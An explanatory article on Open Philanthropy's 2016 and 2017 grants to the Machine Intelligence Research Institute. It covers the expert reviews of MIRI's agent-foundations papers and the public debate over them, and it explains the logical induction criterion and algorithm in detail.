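# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI and the outside review of logical induction

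## The funder, the institute and the research in dispute

In August 2016 the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does mathematical research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons at length and expressed "strong reservations" about the research. In October 2017 it recommended a further $3.75 million over three years. It said the main reason for the increase was a very positive review, by a machine learning researcher it did not name, of one piece of MIRI's work, on "logical induction". It remained sceptical of the research as a whole. Funders of theoretical research face the same problem of how to judge work that few people can assess, and how much to rely on one expert's opinion.

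### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) traced its start to 2011, when GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs, a research arm that would consider any giving opportunity in any sector. GiveWell Labs worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Asana (GiveWell, 2017). The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became a separate company on 1 June 2017. It made its first grant to MIRI while it was still part of GiveWell and its second in the first months after the separation. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

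GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them, while Open Philanthropy looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable. Open Philanthropy also put more weight on the size of the possible gain and made its choices with what Karnofsky called "comfort with debatable judgment calls". MIRI, a mathematics institute working on machines that did not yet exist, could hardly have met GiveWell's standard, but it could be considered under Open Philanthropy's.

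Open Philanthropy generally recommends grants rather than paying them itself. Its staff investigate a grantee, approve a grant conditionally and send a formal recommendation to a funding partner such as Good Ventures, which carries out legal due diligence and pays. The partners made over 98 per cent of the roughly 200 grants that Open Philanthropy conditionally approved in 2016, and the few others did not go ahead because the grantee asked to withdraw. In practice, then, the judgement about MIRI's research rested with Open Philanthropy's staff and the people they consulted.

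Both grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend the money on any of its work. The size of each grant is therefore an imperfect measure of what the funder thought of the research. A funder giving general support is backing an institution's staff, its influence on other people and whatever it decides to do next, and can reasonably give money to a group whose papers it does not much admire.

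### MIRI up to 2016

According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly published essays on why advanced AI might be dangerous, tried to persuade influential people, and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy credited it with writing in depth about the value alignment problem (how to get a powerful AI system to pursue what people actually want) as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention.

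Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name in January, along with "a singular focus on research". The institute no longer ran the conference, and a sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over its courses on reasoning. When Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI as a research group in 2016, MIRI had therefore been doing research full-time for about three years.

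MIRI was also small, with a budget that Open Philanthropy put at about $2 million a year. In 2015 it spent $1.65 million and took in $1.6 million. A $500,000 grant was about a quarter of its annual budget. The second grant averaged $1.25 million a year, and by then Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's spending.

In May 2016, during or close to the funder's investigation, MIRI (2016) announced a second research agenda, on how to make AI systems safe if they descend from present-day machine learning. Three researchers, half the team, would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. One of its eight problems concerns a classifier trained to recognise tanks from photographs in which every tank is under a cloudy sky and every other scene is sunny. The classifier should detect that its training does not settle how to label a tank in sunshine, and request clarification.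 MIRI acknowledged that such problems had "more obvious connections to the leading paradigms" in AI than its older work, which was the subject of the dispute.

### Agent foundations and its four topics

MIRI published the older agenda in December 2014. It retitled the document "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from the machine learning agenda, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). An "agent" here is any system that forms beliefs about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) covers how to build agents that accept correction and how to teach them human values, but the largest part of the agenda is "highly reliable agent design". Its four topics are meant to lead to a complete and principled description of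 good reasoning and decision-making, leaving efficiency for later.

The first is induction by an agent that is part of the world it studies. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives data one bit at a time and guesses the next bit. It considers every computable process that could be producing the data, gives simpler processes more weight, and drops those that the data contradict. This is far too slow to use, but it is complete as a definition. It also assumes that the predictor is outside its environment and connected to it only by the stream of bits. A real machine is made of the same matter as everything around it, and can be damaged, copied or switched off. Its hypotheses would therefore have to be worlds that contain the machine, and nobody had defined that set of worlds or said how to rank them by simplicity. Specifying the agent's goal is also difficult.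 An ideal agent that maximises a reward signal has a strong incentive to seize control of the signal. An agent whose goal is to produce diamond has to identify carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and still be able to identify them after it learns that atoms are made of smaller things.

The second topic is decision theory. An agent could choose by working out what would happen under each available action and picking the best, but a deterministic computer program will take only one of those actions, so it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up better off if neither betrays than if both do. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as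 fixed, because nothing the program does can physically affect it, and therefore recommends betrayal. Yet the two moves are bound to match, so the program would do better by cooperating. A better theory would take account of that logical link. It would also have to define what counts as a copy, including whether the same algorithm in another programming language qualifies, or a program that agrees 98 per cent of the time.

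The later grant depended on the third topic, logical uncertainty. This is uncertainty about things that logic already settles but that a person has not had time to work out. Most uncertainty is instead about facts that a person could learn only by looking, such as how a coin landed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not computed that digit, and knows of no pattern in the digits, would sensibly say that the chance is about 1 in 10.

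Ordinary probability theory has no room for that answer. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A:

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

Suppose the digit is 7. Then the claim is a truth of arithmetic, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the rule, it must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the digit is not 7, the same argument gives the claim's negation probability 1 and the claim probability 0. Either way, the reasoner can't assign 1/10 and must in effect have already calculated the digit. A computer can calculate this digit, but the theory requires the same for the 10^100th digit, which no computer is going to calculate.

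An obvious repair is to apply the rule only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this gives no guidance on which probabilities to hold before the proof arrives, which is the problem to be solved. Earlier attempts had run into various problems. Soares and Fallenstein mention one proposal, by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, that has attractive properties but that no computer program can even approximate. MIRI's own answer, the criterion called logical induction, came in 2016. The problem mattered to MIRI because progress on the first two topics depended on it, and because a machine that predicts the result of running a piece of software, or reasons about a world containing itself, nearly always has to judge logical claims it has not yet proved.

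The last topic is reasoning about more capable agents, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge. A system that improves itself has to decide whether to trust its successor. It cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. It could instead argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons in much the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. A system that simply assumes its own soundness as a principle falls into contradiction. Research on this topic looks for a weaker form of trust that avoids the contradiction.

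### The case for doing theory first

MIRI's argument that people worried about dangerous AI should work on such things starts from a small experiment. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution left out the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. MIRI (2015) argues that tests in a simulation would not have exposed the flaw, since no one would have thought to simulate radio reception. It adds that a search process much more capable than its designers would find many more unexpected solutions like this, and the designers might discover the mistake only when they could no longer correct it.

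On this view, testing is necessary, but someone also has to understand why the system should work outside the test. Soares and Fallenstein say designers need to know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system solves it. The second question has to wait until the system exists, but the first is theoretical and can be studied now. Designers who skip the first question would have to judge their machines by intuition, and would find errors in the basic design late or not at all.

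MIRI looked for the gaps by asking which problems would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. It used chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play it perfectly, by searching the full tree of possible moves. No computer can complete that search, and 46 years passed before a practical program, Deep Blue, beat the world champion. But programmers who lacked the idea of a game tree would not have known where to begin. MIRI thought that people who wanted a machine to fill the world with diamond were still in Poe's position, because they could not write the program even for a computer the size of Jupiter.

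The oscillator is good evidence that tests miss things, but weaker evidence for this remedy, because the engineers lacked a fact about circuit boards that a theory of ideal reasoning would not have supplied. The chess story supports MIRI's case only if future AI systems are cut-down versions of the ideal procedure, as Deep Blue was of Shannon's tree search. MIRI itself observed that researchers were getting deep neural networks to do more and more with little theory of why they worked. The designers of such a network don't write down a model of the world or a rule for decisions; if the network has either, it emerged from training. A perfect account of rational belief might therefore explain very little about the systems people build. Soares and Fallenstein accepted the risk that early work would "turn out to be irrelevant", but thought it a smaller risk than making no preparations.

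### Karnofsky's critique and the shortage of judges

One of the people who decided on the 2016 grant had raised this doubt publicly before the agenda existed. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of GiveWell, posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, a web forum where many of its supporters gathered, and explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. He made three main objections. The institute hoped to prove mathematically that a powerful AI's goals were safe, but he thought that switching on such a machine would still end badly more than nine times in ten, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that works like Google Maps, which displays the best route and leaves the driving to the user. Finally, he thought the institute's picture of the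 future was so specific that the "most likely fate" of its theory was irrelevance.

Some of these criticisms became dated when the institute's programme changed, and the 2014 agenda is in part an attempt to state the problems more exactly. The charge of irrelevance could still be made against the new work. Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were harsher: it published little, it had lost $118,803 of a $541,080 budget to theft in 2009, and it avoided tests of its competence. He wanted to see "impressive endorsements" from outsiders, and said that clear statements of support from two prominent backers, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, would shift his views somewhat. He rejected the argument that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and largely agreed, saying that the complaints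 were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted that in the institute's favour. He also called reducing extinction risks a promising area for philanthropy, and by 2016, as executive director of Open Philanthropy, he was helping to spend money on it.

Endorsements of MIRI's work were hard to get, whatever its quality. MIRI was outside academia, and Open Philanthropy observed that its work did not always belong to any academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to evaluate it. A logician could check the proofs without having any view on whether they would make an AI system safer, and most machine learning researchers had never had reason to think about either the proofs or their relevance to safety. MIRI also chose problems partly because they were "uncrowded", meaning that few others were working on them, which further limited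 the number of potential reviewers.

There was also no agreed target to measure progress against. Garrabrant and colleagues write that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty, and that researchers had fallen back on listing properties a good reasoner should have. A reviewer could confirm that a theorem was correct without knowing whether it was the one needed. Open Philanthropy nonetheless had five of MIRI's recent results reviewed in 2016 by its own advisors and a group of academics, most of whom were unimpressed.

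## The 2016 review and the $500,000 grant

Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, led the investigation. MIRI sent him five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned towards newer staff, because it wanted to know whether an additional researcher would do valuable work. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who was by then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. These were sensible reasons, but they meant the five results were not chosen on quality alone.

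The other technical advisors were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four advisors reviewed each of the four results that had been written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Three papers received two external reviews each, and the fourth received one because people with the right background were hard to find. That makes seven reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy did not explain the discrepancy. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, by MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), includes the email in which Beckstead divided up the questions. The external reviewers were to judge the arguments, their novelty and difficulty, and their contribution to understanding reasoning with limited powers of deduction. Only the advisors had to judge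 whether the work would reduce the risks from AI.

The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI thought more impressive than its older work. MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so no external reviewer saw it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risks, heard a presentation in person and wrote reviews. This gave logical induction fewer reviewers than any other result. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might matter for safety. At the end, the staff and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

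### Three papers and nine reviews

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external and four internal reviews. A fourth paper, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, got very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish.

Reviewers thought most highly of *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. HOL is a formal logic in which software can check proofs. The paper considers a self-improving program that must decide whether to trust its successor. Such a program cannot prove its own logic sound, but it can prove a slightly weaker one sound. The paper measures a logic's strength by how many "inaccessible cardinals" it assumes. These are sets so large that standard mathematics cannot prove they exist. If n + 1 of them exist, then any formula proved by assuming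 n of them is true. Each successor must assume one fewer set than the program before it, so a longer chain of successors needs a stronger assumption at the start.

The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support a tower of any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year, though planning it took "nontrivial conceptual leaps". The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a self-updating program and did not seem to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need.

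The two advisors who reviewed the paper respected it but doubted that the problem would arise, because neither expected practical AI systems to work by proving theorems about themselves. One thought it about as promising as other safety research, and the other thought it less promising than usual. Soares answered that MIRI did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers, and that it used logic because logic was the best mathematical language for claims such as "this program outputs 7". He argued that if an ideal method fails when it reasons about itself, a rule of thumb that approximates it probably won't work well either. The argument depends on practical systems approximating such a method, which the advisors saw little reason to expect.

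*Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, is about assigning probabilities to all the statements of arithmetic. No computer program can calculate a full set of probabilities that obeys the usual rules, so the paper settles for a program that approaches one. Given a number n and a formula f, the program returns an estimate M(n, f), which gets closer to a fixed probability as n grows:

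M(n, f) → Pr(f) as n → ∞.

Many useless programs would pass that test, so the paper adds requirements on the intermediate estimates. For example, these estimates must converge along certain sequences of formulas in which each formula implies the next.

One external reviewer thought the theorems were correct but could not see why these were the right requirements. The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential in n, roughly 2^(2^n), which already has 309 digits at n = 10. The reviewer also strongly suspected that anyone who stopped the program early would have no general way to tell how far the estimate was from its limit. After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted an example in which the algorithm gave sensible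 probabilities and earlier methods did not.

The advisor's main objection was that the paper dealt with how strong a reasoner is in the long run rather than how safe it is. A system that misses a pattern may be harmless if it accounts for its own uncertainty, while one that meets the paper's requirements may still assign certainty to something it has not proved, provided that it would correct the mistake with more computing time. Soares conceded that the lack of examples was a weakness. He was less worried about the doubly exponential running time, because it was an improvement on the existing ideal methods, which no computer could run at all.

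*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, did worst in the review. It studies a learner that makes a prediction at each step with the help of a panel of forecasters and finds out the right answer only later. The delays represent calculations that take longer and longer to finish. A learner that gets answers promptly can do nearly as well on average as the best forecaster on the panel, but it may fail to when the delays can grow without limit. For example, if the nth answer arrives after e^n steps, the learner has seen only about 13 answers after a million steps. The paper proves that, even with such delays, a learner can come to match a forecaster who makes the best possible prediction at every step, if the panel includes one and the scoring of errors meets a technical condition.

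One external reviewer thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write up a correct proof. These estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, even though the difficulty of a proof looks like the most objective thing a reviewer could assess.

The reviewer who gave the longer estimate had also found gaps in the proof and decided that it did not establish the result, though considerable effort could probably repair it. One step used an upper limit on the probability that a quantity exceeds a fixed number, but substituted a number that itself depended on chance. This is invalid because if the number happens to be the quantity itself, the event is certain regardless of the limit. Another step assumed, without proof, that a series of random variables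 formed a Markov chain, in which each variable depends on the past only through the one before it. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor posted an erratum that confirmed the Markov property and clarified what the variables depended on, and MIRI updated the paper. Soares's reply did not address the first gap, for which the reviewer had suggested a fix.

The same reviewer asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters who have done well so far. Soares pointed to an example in the paper where that method fails. In the example, one toss of a fair coin settles the answers to a whole run of questions. After a long run of heads, the method puts nearly all its weight on the forecaster who always says heads, although the next toss is as uncertain as ever. The standard method was therefore unsuitable, but a specialist had read the paper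 closely without seeing why. Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of the harsher review and said that neither this paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in how hard the two papers' methods were to combine, and that difficulty led to logical induction.

### The forecasts and the weight of a bad review

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict the verdicts. Soares gave these probabilities for the external reviews:

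| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | External reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One meh, one between meh and bad |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both bad |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Good (one review) |

The reviewers did not use these labels, so the last column is an interpretation of what they wrote. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and mostly in line with the forecasts. That is a fair description of the overall tone, but less so of the individual papers. Soares thought "meh" was the most likely verdict on all three, but one did better than that and another did worse. He had also written that serious technical flaws would surprise him. He correctly predicted that readers of *Asymptotic Convergence* would complain that it neglected standard simplifications.

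MIRI had warned, too, that reviewers with so little time to discuss the work would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, their verdict could not tell the funder much. A bad review counts against a piece of work only to the extent that bad work is more likely to get one than good work. Soares, who believed in the research, gave an 80 per cent chance that a reviewer would call *Inductive Coherence* bad or meh. Suppose that someone who thought the research poor would have said 95 per cent. A funder who started at even odds that the work was good should then, after one such review, lower the probability only to

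0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

But a group doing poor research would have every reason to give the same warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, went further in comments he wrote before the reviews. He expected the techniques that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, so that most reviewers would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right, but on his view calling a result easy is no criticism of it, and it becomes hard to know what would count as failure.

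The specific findings are better evidence of the work's quality than the overall grades. Careless work is more likely to have gaps in its proofs, and a reviewer is unlikely to say of poor work that only 20 people could have started it. Open Philanthropy knew of MIRI's warning but went ahead because it saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

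### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It reported that its advisors thought the output was what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

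Open Philanthropy held its conclusion about the research's potential more tentatively. Some advisors thought that versions of the research could be valuable if pursued effectively, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. But there was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on society.

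Soares agreed that, by default, people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He disagreed about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of system came first. Even good reviewers could not settle either question by reviewing individual papers.

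With $1.5 million a year for two years, MIRI could have hired four to six more researchers and stopped giving priority to fundraising. Open Philanthropy decided against giving that much mainly because it had doubts about the research. But it thought a case could be made for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and several of its reasons for giving something had little to do with the papers. Its advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early writing on value alignment. MIRI had inspired or helped other researchers, and had given substantial early support to two organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded. MIRI's senior staff had also spent several times as long on the review as charities usually do when GiveWell pays them to take part, which seemed to justify a small part of the grant.

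Open Philanthropy also allowed for the possibility that its assessment was wrong or would soon be out of date. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and if its research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because traditional funders were unlikely to pay for the research. The machine learning agenda had barely begun. MIRI also rated logical induction above its older work, but Open Philanthropy could not be sure about that until it had a paper to review. Whatever the research produced, a grant would probably add to the small number of people working on AI safety. It would also support a group that was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches and might therefore notice how they could go wrong.

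Open Philanthropy's reservations went beyond the mathematics. It thought MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. Apart from Taylor, a recent hire, MIRI's staff had very little practical experience with machine learning. Open Philanthropy's intuition was that safety research works best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning.

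Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 as the amount that would best signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. It expected to give similar amounts to good academic groups, though not the very best ones. It said MIRI's research alone was worth less than that of the good academic groups, but that MIRI's other contributions made up much of the difference.

Open Philanthropy saw a "strong chance" of renewing the grant after a year, partly because steady support would help MIRI plan. It planned to reassess more deeply after two years. To renew then, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

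### Poor research or poor communication

In October 2016 MIRI answered questions on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Gregory Lewis, a contributor to the forum, thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, but the review still worried him. He could accept that the agenda might turn out to be irrelevant, because he thought the field needed a variety of approaches. He was more troubled that experts had found the work unimpressive.

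Soares and a colleague attributed much of the result to the difficulty of conveying MIRI's reasons to outsiders. Lewis thought it more likely that MIRI was "barking up the wrong tree" or not doing much good research. He struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent 100 hours on its agenda. Lewis wrote that blaming the adverse review on a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He saw little prospect of MIRI working with the wider AI community if it could not convince someone like Dewey.

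Soares replied that the papers were ill suited to the test. He said the results in *Asymptotic Convergence* and *Inductive Coherence* were easy once someone had thought to look for them, and that the proof in the former had taken less than a week. He was more impressed by Garrabrant's insight that a good reasoner must both respect logical relations between statements and recognize statistical patterns among them, and that the obvious way of getting either ability excludes the other. He thought the reviewers had mostly assessed how hard it was to turn this insight into a theorem. Lewis answered that if MIRI knew the papers were technically weak, sending them was a surprising error, and that he would have sent the best papers by academic standards. But MIRI had published only ten papers on its agendas in the relevant 15 months. It had also submitted a paper on a problem in game theory that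 Soares expected to impress reviewers more, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

Soares blamed himself for part of the outcome. Dewey had asked which specific failures an AI system would exhibit if its designers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly, when he should have explained that MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote up what he had understood, and Soares discovered many misunderstandings. Soares had also told Beckstead that the external reviews of MIRI's papers would not be very informative. He meant that the papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability, whoever read them. He believed Open Philanthropy took him to mean only that outsiders would misjudge the papers, and so it gave weight to its own advisors' reviews of them.

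Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who announced a donation to MIRI that November, provided some evidence of a communication gap. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), he recalled that MIRI's staff had repeatedly failed to explain something to him and then succeeded more than a year later. He had once thought decision theory pretty irrelevant to AI safety but now saw ways it might matter. He also called Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI's progress quite unfair, because framing a problem well can be the hard part. Steinhardt, one of the advisors, replied that he and other reviewers cared a lot about that kind of contribution. He quoted external reviewers who had asked whether MIRI's definitions suited the problems they were meant for, a separate question from whether the theorems were hard to prove.

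His examples weaken Soares's claim that the reviewers had mostly assessed technical difficulty. A longer conversation might have answered some of their doubts about motivation, but it would not have fixed gaps in a proof. Lewis bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation would be no more favourable, but he acknowledged that if logical induction "takes off", MIRI's shortage of tangible achievements would probably resolve itself.

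## What the logical induction paper showed

*Logical Induction* was already public when Lewis made his bet. MIRI announced it in September 2016 in *New paper*, which traced the work to a clash between MIRI's earlier methods. *Inductive Coherence* had dealt with logical relations, such as the fact that a program cannot output both 3 and 4 on the same run, and *Asymptotic Convergence* with statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of pi. Garrabrant found a single requirement that covers both.

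### Probabilities as prices

The requirement adapts an old argument about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the ordinary rules of probability by pointing out that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who thinks rain and no rain are each 60 per cent likely would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Only one ticket will pay out, so this person is certain to lose 20 cents.

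A reasoner with limited time to think cannot meet the argument's standard. A bookmaker who has calculated a distant digit of pi can always win money from someone who has not, so only a reasoner who already knew every logical fact would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power and requiring only that none of them can win unlimited money at limited risk. They credit part of the inspiration to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued that philosophers should pay attention to how much computing a problem requires.

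The exact definition has four parts:

- A deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of proved statements. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A market gives every statement a price between 0 and 1 each day. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.30 means a probability of 30 per cent.
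- A trader is a betting strategy. Each day it looks at all the prices so far, including that day's, and orders shares to buy or sell. An efficiently computable trader must work out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price cannot flip it from buying to selling.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit.

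To make "possible" precise, let H(n) be everything the trader holds after n days, including cash spent or received. Call an assignment of true and false to all statements "plausible" on day n if it obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything on the list so far. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ value of H(n) in world W : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

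has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader might lose what it has spent. From then on every share is certain to pay $1, and the profit grows by 50 cents a day without end.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

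The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Any market that meets it is a logical inductor.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The main theorem is that, for any deductive process, some computer program meets the criterion. The proof builds such a program. The result isn't obvious, since the program must withstand infinitely many traders.

The algorithm lists all the efficiently computable traders and uses the first n of them on day n. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, scaling down a copy's trades whenever they might lose more than its budget. It then merges all the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the copies' combined losses to $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the merged trader would exploit it too, because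 it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gain and lose at most $2 on the other copies.

This reduces the problem to setting prices that defeat one opponent. Take some set of prices, see how many shares of each statement the merged trader would buy at those prices, and adjust each price by the rule

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares bought)),

where a sale counts as a negative purchase. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so does the result of the adjustment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one set of prices comes out of the rule unchanged. At those prices the trader either leaves a statement alone, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm cannot always hit such prices exactly, so it searches through fractions until it finds prices at which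 the merged trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its gains over all time then add up to less than

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar,

so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any of the traders inside it.

### The digits of pi

Suppose a market kept pricing the claim "this digit of pi is a 7" at 0.30 for ever later digits. A trader could sell one share for 30 cents and wait for the deductive process to settle the digit before selling another. If the digit is not a 7, the trader keeps the 30 cents. If it is, the trader pays out $1 and is 70 cents down. With 7s making up a tenth of the digits, the average gain per share is

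0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.20.

After 1,000 settled bets the trader would be about $200 ahead. Since it never has more than one unsettled share, its possible losses stay limited while its gains keep growing. A price stuck at 0.05 would fail too, because a trader could pay 5 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average. A trader could exploit any fixed gap that keeps recurring, however small, so the price in a logical inductor must approach 0.10.

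The argument assumes that the digits look random to every efficient trader. If a trader could pick out in advance a group of digits with more 7s than usual, the right price for that group would be higher. The nth claim also can't be about the nth digit, because a trader would have time to calculate it. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digit at a position given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that by n = 4 nobody could write the position out in full. The assumption that these digits look random is a guess, though a very natural one. Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, pointed out that mathematicians had not even proved that pi is normal, which would imply that each digit appears a tenth of the time in the long run.

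### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner, some of them proposed decades earlier. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. The proofs mostly work like the pi example, by showing that if prices lacked the property, some trader could get rich.

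Prices converge, for instance. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60 forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices also obey the ordinary rules of probability. The rule about implication, which seemed to require a reasoner to know every digit of pi in advance, therefore has to hold only eventually.

An earlier algorithm, by Abram Demski, already had consistent beliefs in the limit. Logical induction improved on it by also giving reasonable beliefs before then. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program would prove the claim "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", but this may take millions of days. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth claim on day n nevertheless approaches 1 as n grows. The separate prices of "it outputs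 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" also begin to add up to about 1, long before anyone can tell which is true. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

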